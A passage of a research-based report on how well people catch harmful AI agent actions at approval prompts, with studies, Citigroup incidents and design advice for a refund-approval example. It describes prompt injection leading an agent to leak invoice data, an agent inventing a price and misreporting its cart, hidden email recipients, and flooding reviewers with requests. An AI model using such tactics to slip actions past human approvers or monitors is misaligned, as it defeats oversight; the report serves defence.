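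That alone could produce the whole difference, even if the model reviewer had no effect. Suppose serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that involve production systems and in 1% of the others, whichever mode the user picks. If 59% of the flagged manual sessions and 16% of the flagged auto-mode sessions involve production systems, the overall rates of serious harm are 6.3% and 2.4%.

The users may differ too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites earlier Anthropic data in which experienced users let more actions run without approval but also interrupted their agents more often. If they preferred auto mode, some of its advantage could come from their habit of stepping in. But if they gave their agents longer and riskier tasks, the figures would understate the model reviewer's advantage.

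The percentages are also hard to compare because they cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and 20 in each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged those 20 along with 297 other manual sessions and 813 other auto-mode sessions, the shares would again be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes had the same amount of harm.

Even in a session with manual approval, a broad rule may have let the harmful action through without a person approving it. To measure the effect of the mode itself, Anthropic would have to randomly assign users to one of the two modes and count the harm in all their sessions.

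### Email, purchases and private data

The best available evidence outside programming comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a preregistered study with 113 U.S. residents who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, an airport trip and related errands. The assistant proposed 11 actions needed for the day's tasks and 7 that went beyond them.

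One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They refused 142 of the 238 unrequested actions (59.7%) but only about 6% of the actions the assistant needed to take, so they were telling the two kinds apart.

| Unrequested action | People who approved it (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 |
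| Read recent bank transactions | 12 |
| Read private messages | 12 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 |

An unrequested action isn't always harmful. Many people would welcome a call to the airport, and excluding that item raises the refusal rate from 60% to 68%. Some may also have wanted the insurance.

Taste isn't the only reason for these approvals. Before the simulation, all participants had said which actions the assistant should never take. Another group of 35 people then set general rules, and most chose to have the assistant ask them each time. People in this group received 56 prompts about unrequested actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of those actions.

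A second independent study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), covered email, cloud documents and purchasing. The 20 volunteers who saw a plain approval prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests.

| Study | Approvers | Share of prompts they should have refused | Refused those prompts | Refused other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
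| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | 39% | 59.7% | 5.9% |

People may have done better in the two smaller studies because they saw bad requests so often that they learned to look for them. The wording may also matter, since anyone can understand "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", while reading a shell command takes some knowledge. Session length probably explains little of the gap, because Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% even early in a session. The studies differ in too many ways to separate these causes, but their refusal rates of 45% and 60% are not a safe guide to settings where harmful calls are rare. Nobody in either study, or in Anthropic's test, risked real money or data.

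In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people watched recordings of an agent using websites designed to manipulate visitors. They almost always checked the agent's work when it asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, but checking didn't always reveal the problem. Everyone who supervised a purchase with an extra item slipped into the basket avoided the trick, while only a third avoided one that depended on disguised information. These rates are rough because each task had about a dozen people or fewer.

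People who review an agent's finished work also miss errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people working with an agent that operates a computer got 1 of 9, 5 of 10 and 10 of 12 attempts wrong on three tasks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked an agent's programming work and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. Both results make it less likely that the problem is limited to Anthropic's test, though neither is a refusal rate at an approval prompt.

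### The missing evidence on payments

In Yan's study, 34 people approved 23 of 68 unrequested purchases, about a third. This is the closest thing to a measurement for payments, but the participants were consumers deciding about small sums in a simulation, which is quite different from an employee working through a queue of refunds. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) examines approvals of agents' payments, but with simulated approvers and an assumed rate of fatigue. It can therefore test whether the software shows and enforces the right payment, but not how often a real person would refuse a wrong one.

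A support supervisor might stop a larger share of harmful requests than Anthropic's testers did, because she knows the shop and checking is her job, or a smaller share, because she could see hundreds of correct refunds in a week. If 10 of the agent's 10,000 refund requests were harmful, she would stop one or two at the testers' rate and six at the rate in Yan's study. Neither rate is a sound basis for deciding how much money to risk on her approval.

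The shop can measure how often its supervisors stop a wrong refund by planting some among the real ones. The program must discard the planted refunds whatever the supervisor answers, so that no money moves. They should include subtle mistakes, such as a refund for the intact kettle, as well as obvious ones, and they should be rare enough that supervisors don't start looking for them. The shop also needs to count how many correct refunds the supervisors refuse.

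Such a test takes a long time to give a precise result. At one planted refund per 200 requests, the shop would need 10,000 requests to test 50 planted refunds. If supervisors caught 40 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would still run from about 67% to 89%.

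## Why do people approve actions they should refuse?

People approve harmful actions for at least five reasons. They may trust the agent's answer too readily, stop reading a prompt they have seen many times, stop looking for errors that almost never occur, lack the one fact that would reveal the error, or count on somebody else to catch it. These are often all called "approval fatigue", but showing fewer prompts to a supervisor who approves refunds won't help if the prompts omit what each refund is for.

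Most of the evidence comes from studies of radiologists, doctors, browser users and bank employees, and much of it is older than today's agents. Better models don't make the findings obsolete, because they are about human attention, but applying them to someone who approves refunds still takes some judgement.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. A supervisor who handles a refund herself has to find the order, read the complaint and work out the amount. When an agent has already done this, she only has to agree, and she can easily skip the steps that would have shown her the agent was wrong.

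*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covers both automation bias and complacency, which is paying too little attention to a system because it usually works. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. The same supervisor may approve a refund for the wrong order because the agent proposed it, and overlook a suspicious refund because the agent didn't flag it.

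Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and training or instructions don't prevent automation bias. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention, as they usually do at a support desk.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

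| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time. That group had only five members, so the figure is rough.

The average effect across studies looks smaller. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a systematic review, found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice.

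If a shop's supervisor approves a $450 refund for a lamp when the prompt also shows its price of $45, automation bias may be the cause. To check, the shop could hide the agent's amount on some refunds and ask her to work it out. If she gets those right but approves wrong amounts when the agent supplies them, the agent's answer is probably misleading her.

### Habituation to repeated prompts

People pay less attention to something that keeps appearing without consequences. The largest data set on this comes from browser warnings. Between April and July 2013, Google and Mozilla logged how Chrome and Firefox users responded to about 25 million security warnings. The table shows the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

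| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity (SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Chrome users ignored SSL warnings most often. These were also the most common, with 16.7 million shown, compared with 6.4 million of the other two types combined. Many SSL warnings were also false alarms. Earlier research had found that about 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered one because of a configuration mistake, so clicking through was often reasonable.

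The same pattern appears within Chrome's SSL warnings. The typical time is roughly the median for users who clicked through.

| Problem with the site's certificate | Share of SSL warnings | Clicked through | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name doesn't match the site | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

This is consistent with habituation but doesn't prove it, because the three problems differ in more than frequency and the published figures don't track whether individual users speed up over time. *Your Reputation Precedes You*, by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, suggests another reason people ignore malware warnings. Chrome users consistently obeyed warnings about sites they had never visited, but responded unpredictably when they already knew the site. Some of them may have read the warning and decided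 that the browser was wrong.

Part of the gap between the browsers' click-through rates arises because Firefox could permanently remember that a user had accepted a site's certificate, while Chrome asked every time. Suppose someone turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite its warning. The same behavior produces nine click-throughs in ten warnings (90%) in Chrome, but one in two (50%) in Firefox if it remembers the certificate. Approval rates for two agents are just as hard to compare if only one of them offers "don't ask again".

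In two earlier laboratory studies, participants clicked through similar Firefox warnings 55% to 80% of the time, compared with 33% in real use. Mozilla had changed the wording in the meantime, which may explain part of the difference, but 46% of the participants in one study said they had clicked because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The 13.6% refusal rate in Anthropic's test may also differ from the rate in real use.

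*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) found a similar decline among 112 primary-care clinicians who received automatic reminders about their patients. With each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. Too many requests can exhaust reviewers in the same way, whether they come from a badly configured agent or an attacker.

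A supervisor who answers a familiar prompt faster and faster while catching a smaller share of planted errors shows signs of habituation. If habituation is the cause, she should still catch the same errors in prompts she has rarely seen. Speed alone could mean that she has become good at the job.

### Errors that almost never occur

People also miss rare errors when every item they examine is different. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects, similar to luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were that rare, volunteers gave up on a picture in less time than it took, on average, to find a tool.

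Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that many of these misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing "no". When they let participants correct their previous answer, most of the effect disappeared. But in the same year, Wolfe and other colleagues found that the effect persisted in a harder task with images of luggage, even when participants could correct their answers. At an approval prompt, the cause of the error matters less, because the refund goes out whether the supervisor slipped or misjudged it.

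The effect also appears in ordinary medical work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer into the normal workload of a screening clinic, where about 3 in 1,000 patients have cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. When some of the same radiologists read the cases in a set where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

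People may have done better in the two small approval studies partly because bad requests were common in them. A training exercise full of wrong refunds would likewise overstate the share of them that the shop's supervisors catch in a normal week.

A supervisor may approve wrong refunds because she has stopped expecting errors, even though she knows what they look like. The sign of this is that she catches a larger share of errors when the shop plants the same ones more often. For example, she might catch six in ten when one in 200 refunds is wrong, but nine in ten when a fifth of them are wrong.

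### Missing information

A supervisor who reads every word of an approval prompt can still approve a harmful call if the prompt leaves out the fact that matters, as happened with the mistaken kettle refund.

Putting a fact behind a link barely helps, because few people click it. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of SSL warnings. No Firefox user in the sample opened the warning's technical details. Of those who went on to the dialog for accepting the site, 3% looked at the certificate, which was supposed to prove the site's identity.

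Users responded differently when the warning itself stated the problem. Chrome's warning briefly explained what was wrong, and users clicked through it 57% to 82% of the time, depending on which of the three common problems it described. Firefox listed the problem only in a later dialog, where users confirmed 80% to 87% of the time for the same three problems. The comparison is imperfect because Firefox users who reached that dialog had already decided to continue.

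When the approval prompt leaves out information, careful supervisors do no better than careless ones. The shop can check for this by asking a supervisor, just after she approves a refund, which item it was for. If she can't answer from the prompt, the prompt is at fault.

### Several approvers

When several people share responsibility for a decision, each may do less because the others are there. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané had students talk over an intercom with someone who then seemed to have a seizure. Among students who believed they were the only listener, 85% reported the emergency before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

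Each session had only one real participant, and the other voices were recordings. If two people each acted with a probability of 62%, independently of each other, the chance that at least one acted would be 1 − 0.38², or about 86%. For five people at 31%, it would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. On these figures, adding people wouldn't have made help more likely. Later research found that the effect is weaker in plainly dangerous emergencies.

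*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports an experiment on industrial inspection, a task closer to an approval queue. In it, 42 people looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half checked boards that a robot had already inspected. Towards the end of the session, people working alone found an average of 4.2 of the 5 defects that the robot had missed, compared with 3.3 for those working after the robot. Both groups spent about the same amount of time and looked at nearly the whole board, so people in the robot group probably paid less attention to what they were looking at. The result is hard to separate from automation bias, because trust in the robot could also explain it.

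The shop can test for this cause by planting errors and comparing how many the same supervisor catches when she approves alone and when she knows a colleague will also check. If she catches fewer with a colleague, expecting the second check is lowering her effort. If two approvers almost never disagree, that is weaker evidence, because both may be right.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the incident.

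The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the one for the dollar value. Both fields accept a number, so the order was well formed. The trader then checked one other field, which normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. Its data feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

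A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, which traders may dismiss, and chose to override them without reading the whole list. Sixty-five of the warnings were for hard blocks, limits that a trader can't override, and these stopped part of the order.

| What happened | Single-stock orders | Value |
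|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the whole basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248bn |
| Trading system didn't accept | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Stayed active until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order about 14 minutes later, and lost $48 million.

Several of the five causes probably contributed to the override. The one warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list, and the software had replaced the figure with a note that market data was lacking. Habituation probably contributed too. After a smaller mistake on the same desk in November 2020, a trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Internal auditors had also reported in 2020 that managers didn't monitor how traders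 overrode soft limits.

At the next step, though, the trader was shown the correct number. A "Final Trade Confirmation" box gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended, and the trader clicked "OK". It's unclear from the notices whether the trader read the number.

The hard blocks worked as the firm had set them, but most of the orders fell below the limits. The block on value allowed up to $2 billion per stock, and the average order in this basket was about $1.3 billion. The firm's New York desk had a $4 billion block on the total value of a basket, and the FCA concludes that the same block in London would have cancelled the entire order. The firm added one in London eleven days after the incident. That block would still allow an order for $580 million, ten times what the trader intended, with only soft warnings to stop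 it.

The people monitoring the trade did no better. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders while it was busy trying to find out why the market was falling. Another monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

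The trader found the mistake through a separate system that shows how much the desk gains or loses when the market moves. That system should have shown a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing quickly.

### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) made the case public, citing an internal account of the event and people familiar with it.

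Four payments totalling $280 had become stuck after a check for sanctions violations. The bank's technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros. The employee needed to delete the zeros but didn't. A colleague assigned to check the transaction also missed the error, and the bank processed the transaction at the start of the next business day.

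Ninety minutes later, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the credit several hours after that, and no money left the bank. The company says its other controls would also have stopped the money from leaving.

Gandel and Franklin don't report what the checker saw or why they missed the error, so blaming spread responsibility would be a guess. Habituation to this screen seems unlikely, because employees rarely used it. The case shows that a second reviewer can miss an error of almost any size, but not how often this happens, because errors that reviewers catch don't make the news. The bank recorded ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before, but those counts also leave out errors caught before processing.

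A maximum on the amount field, even one as high as a trillion dollars, would have rejected this payment before anyone had to check it.

### Do experts do better?

Someone who runs a production database might object that these studies of students searching pictures for tools hardly apply to her. Unlike the students, she can read the command, knows what her system normally does, and will have to repair it if she approves the wrong thing.

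Hospital records partly support her. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Overriding an alert can be the correct decision. *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (Wong and colleagues, 2018) examined 2,448 overridden drug alerts and judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. The inappropriate overrides were about six times as likely as the appropriate ones to involve actual or potential harm to the patient.

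Expertise didn't protect clinicians equally well against every kind of error. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 medication alerts in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Clinicians overrode alerts about allergies and alerts about doses for patients with weak kidneys at nearly the same rate (77% and 78%), but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides.

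Overriding an alert also differs from approving an agent's call because the doctor is defending her own plan, not accepting a machine's. The mammogram experiment is closer to approving an agent's call. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones but still gave the wrong rating in over half the cases.

Technical skill did not consistently protect users in the browser data. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 35% of Firefox's warnings about fake sites, compared with 9% for Windows users. But in Chrome, Linux users clicked through fewer malware warnings than Windows users did. Some Linux users may have known that a site was safe, or deliberately opened a dangerous one to study it.

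The trading case is stronger evidence against the objection. The Bank of England, which the PRA is part of, calls the 2022 trader experienced. The trader was using the desk's own software for a routine kind of trade, but still dismissed 646 soft warnings and then confirmed a total of $196 billion. The same trader recognised the mistake within minutes when a different system showed a negative exposure where there should have been a positive one. Knowledge of the desk helped there because it gave the trader an expected figure to compare with the one on the screen, whereas the pop-up only prompted a choice between two buttons.

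## Can approval prompts be designed so that people catch more?

Better prompts probably do help people catch more, but the evidence comes from small studies. In the most relevant one, volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with a plain prompt and 24.2% with a prompt that stated the action's consequences. With the second prompt, they also took twice as long to decide and refused slightly more legitimate requests. In another study, a clearer display of an agent's work made people more confident but didn't help them catch more wrong answers.

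### A permitted email with forbidden contents

Hossain and colleagues begin with an agent that reconciles a company's supplier invoices. The user tells it to send the external auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection in one supplier's note causes the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for approval to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

Nothing in that request looks wrong. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Someone who sees only the request can't know that the file contains data the user didn't want to share. A gate that checks only the tool and the recipient would also allow the request.

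Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because people can recognise it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a banned recipient, is visible in the request itself. The mistaken kettle refund resembles a cumulative violation, because the call looks wrong only when compared with the customer's message about a lamp.

### Four versions of the prompt

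The study had 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four prompts. Each person decided on 12 requests about email, cloud documents or purchasing, which makes 960 decisions in total. The four prompts showed increasing amounts of help:

- The plain prompt gave a short description of the action.
- Another version added the exact arguments of the tool call.
- The full log also showed the user's original instruction and every earlier step, in order of time.
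- The stated consequence used the same facts as the log but arranged them differently. The original instruction came first, and a statement above the buttons connected the earlier steps to the pending one.

For the invoices, the approver saw from that statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. Approvers had to judge for themselves whether this broke the user's instruction, and could open the steps behind the statement to check it.

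| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Stated consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and there is weaker evidence that arranging those facts better also helps. After adjusting for differences such as task length, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the stated consequence lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so it includes no effect. People decided about five seconds faster with the stated consequence.

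When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, but 30 decisions per version are too few to be sure.

A bigger problem is that half the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than real reviewers face. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary work, so people would probably miss a larger share of them there with any of the four prompts.

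The even split also makes it harder to see how many legitimate requests people would refuse in practice. Suppose the shop's supervisors reviewed 10,000 refunds, 10 of them harmful, and performed as the volunteers did. Replacing the plain prompt with one that states the consequence would stop about three more harmful refunds, but the supervisors would also refuse about 580 more legitimate ones and, at the median times, spend roughly 47 more hours reading. The shop could justify that for large refunds but hardly for every $10 one.

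### Where the statement comes from

In the user study, the researchers made sure the consequence statements were correct. A real system needs software to produce them. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's tool calls and their effects and ignores the agent's own description of its work. When the agent writes a file, the monitor records every input and everything those inputs came from:

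ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(input *k*)

The new file therefore inherits the full history of every input, even those the agent copied nothing from. Correct totals also come from the raw rows, so the monitor must also take into account what the agent did with them.

The monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations and wrongly flagged 5 of 120 harmless actions. It caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations, but only 51 when some events were missing from its data and 16 when the researchers removed its running record of the task. If the monitor misses a violation, the approver gets no warning. A wrong statement could be worse, because the approver may trust it instead of checking. Nobody in the user study saw a wrong statement, so we don't know how many people would have noticed one.

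Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor as a gate that blocked every action it flagged or couldn't assess. In 120 attacked runs each, two small models carried out 52 and 58 unauthorised actions without the gate, and 6 and 7 with it. With the gate, each model completed four fewer of its 120 ordinary runs. Where the monitor can determine whether an action is authorised, blocking unauthorised actions makes more sense than asking a person to notice a warning. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases where the monitor lacks evidence, with a note of what is missing.

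### More confidence, same misses

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of how people check an agent that uses a web browser. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants could read a long log of the agent's steps, but they didn't reliably catch its mistakes. One person read in the log that the agent had put three items in an online shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two. On another task, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and made one up in six runs, and only three of the six participants noticed.

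The researchers then tried three shorter displays of finished work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. These figures are only a rough guide because each display came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable.

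For the final study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for the rest. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgments out of 48. Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and both extra correct judgments were about answers that were right, which implies that the gain didn't come from catching more errors.

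When participants found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one, but the study is so small that this difference could be due to chance. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

The checklist may have caused some of that confidence. It put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false. An approval prompt that repeats the agent's claims could mislead a supervisor in the same way. But these participants checked finished answers and had about five minutes for each, and many repeated the task themselves in the browser. The results may therefore not apply to approvals.

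### Can more prompts catch fewer harmful actions?

Prompts with more information take longer to read, which is a reason to show fewer of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, from June 2026, argues that showing fewer can also be safer. In its model, a reviewer catches every harmful action up to some capacity *C*. Each further prompt then lowers the chance of catching a harmful action by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20%:

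*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of prompts so far. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a harmful action at the 45th prompt and a 20% chance at the 65th. Each extra prompt gives the reviewer a chance to stop one action but makes her less likely to stop later harmful ones, so beyond some point extra prompts do more harm than good.

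The paper applies this formula to 125 actions by programming agents, 83 of which needed a person's approval or should never have run. A program scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about everything |
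|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result comes from a model in which no person reviewed the actions, and it follows largely from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, as the paper acknowledges. The percentages also depend on a set of actions of which two thirds were dangerous. A shop whose refunds are mostly correct would probably do best by asking for approval on a much smaller share of them.

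Anthropic's test with planted commands supports the assumption that attention declines, but not the assumption that the reviewer starts out perfect. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

Yan's study offers a direct comparison of people who saw different numbers of prompts, and those who saw fewer did not catch more.

| Who decided which actions needed a prompt | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved at a prompt |
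|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every action had one | 18 | 40.3% |
| A language model | 10 | 46.1% |
| The participant, through rules set in advance | 10.9 on average | 66.8% |

Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the study isn't a clean test of capacity. The people who set rules also saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had asked to decide on, and may have been more open to those. Still, the study shows that cutting the number of prompts isn't enough to make people careful. The shop should drop the prompts that its gate can handle and improve the rest.

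The program should also limit how many approval requests an agent can have waiting. In the model, an attacker who hides one harmful request behind 50 routine actions succeeds 40% of the time if the program asks about nearly all of them. *Approve What, Exactly?* tested seven tools for building agents and found that none capped approval requests within a run. In five, a single reply from the agent's model could create 20 pending approvals.

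### Approve plans as well as steps

Agents can ask for approval less often if people approve a plan that covers several steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that do this, such as the programming agent Devin, which asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single permission requests, which may mean that people also read plans more carefully.

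However, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* cites earlier work in which involving users in planning didn't lead them to trust the agent appropriately. A plan also can't cover what the agent discovers later. In the invoice example, the user would have been right to approve a plan to reconcile the invoices and send the totals, because the agent hadn't yet read the supplier's note.

The program should therefore ask again before a step that the shop can't undo. But according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), current agents typically run a task from start to finish, and users inspect only the result. With such an agent, a user would learn of a refund only after it had gone out.

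The gate can also check actions against facts from an approved plan. If a support worker approves "refund the lamp on order A-20817", the program can store that order number and refuse a refund on any other order. The kettle refund would then fail even if nobody spotted it.

### Show the effect and the original instruction

If the agent does ask to refund the kettle, the shop could show its supervisor this prompt:

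```text
PAY $60.00 to the customer's original card
Item:              Kettle (order A-20790)
Customer's words:  "My lamp arrived broken. I want my money back."
Earlier refunds:   None on this order
Agent's reason:    "Lamp arrived broken" (not checked)
```

The shop's program takes the item, the amount and the earlier refunds from its records, and copies the customer's words from her message. Only the last line comes from the agent. The supervisor can see the mismatch between the kettle and the lamp without opening another screen.

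Hossain and colleagues provide the main support for this design. They found that unsafe approvals fell as people saw the arguments, the instruction and the history. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite design in reports of file damage, where prompts showed users a command but not its effect on their files.

An approval prompt should generate its description of an action's effect from the call itself, not from the agent's account of it. *Approve What, Exactly?* gives the example of an email with a hidden extra recipient. The agent's description mentions only the person the user named, while a prompt generated from the call lists both recipients. The approvers in the paper's tests were language models, so the results don't show how often people would notice the extra name.

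### Tie the approval to the exact call

A good prompt is useless if the program then runs a different call. EU rules for remote payments deal with a similar problem by requiring the customer's confirmation code to match the amount and the payee. If either changes, the code stops working. *Approve What, Exactly?* applies the same idea to every argument of an agent's call:

1. The program stores the pending call and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any argument changes.
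2. It builds the approval prompt from the stored call.
3. The person's approval applies only to that digest, expires after a set time and works once.
4. The program runs the stored call. If the agent submits different arguments, the program refuses them and needs a new approval.

Many developer tools don't tie an approval to the call's arguments by default. Of the eight approval mechanisms that could be tested in the paper, three did, one did so only partly, and four allowed the arguments to change after approval. Five mechanisms would also run an approved call twice if someone restored an earlier saved state of the run, so a refund could be paid twice.

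Even when the command that runs exactly matches the one approved, it can have effects the person didn't expect. In *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), Claude Code ran an approved command that saves selected changes to a project. The project contained a script that ran before each save and added all the remaining changed files. In 9 of 20 runs, the command ran exactly as approved but also saved an edit that the approval wasn't meant to cover. There was no attacker, and a defence that compared the approved call with the executed one made no significant difference. Wang set up the script on purpose, so this rate isn't an estimate of how often the problem occurs in ordinary projects.

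The program also needs to check the records again just before it acts. Suppose a supervisor approves the $45 lamp refund at 10:00, but a colleague refunds the lamp before the program resumes at 10:20. The arguments still match the approval, so only running the gate again will stop the second payment. If a fact shown in the prompt has changed, the supervisor should decide again.

### When nobody answers

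If nobody answers an approval request before it expires, the program should refuse the call, as OpenAI advises for cybersecurity work. Otherwise, an attacker could get a call through by waiting until reviewers are too busy to answer. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of this rule.

The rule delays customers with genuine complaints, so the program should alert someone before a request expires. It should also stop the agent from filling the queue with repeated requests. The system in *Approve What, Exactly?* merges identical requests and locks out an agent after three denials. These limits reduce an attacker's chances, but repeated requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time in the paper's simulations. Those figures depend on assumed rates of human error.

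### Test the new prompt

Besides measuring how attentive supervisors are, planted refunds can show whether a new prompt works better than the old one. The shop could show each version to half its supervisors, plant the same wrong refunds in both groups, and compare how many each group catches and how many correct refunds each refuses. Asking supervisors whether they like the new prompt isn't a substitute, because participants in the browser study became more confident without catching more errors.

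Comparing two versions of a prompt takes more data than roughly checking one. If supervisors catch 60% of planted errors with the old version and 80% with the new one, the shop needs about 80 planted errors per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one planted error in every 200 refunds, that takes 32,000 refunds in total. A smaller shop could run a short practice session with more frequent errors. Catch rates for both versions would be higher than in real work, but a large gap between them would still be a reason to try the better version on real refunds.

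## Can a second model do the approver's job?

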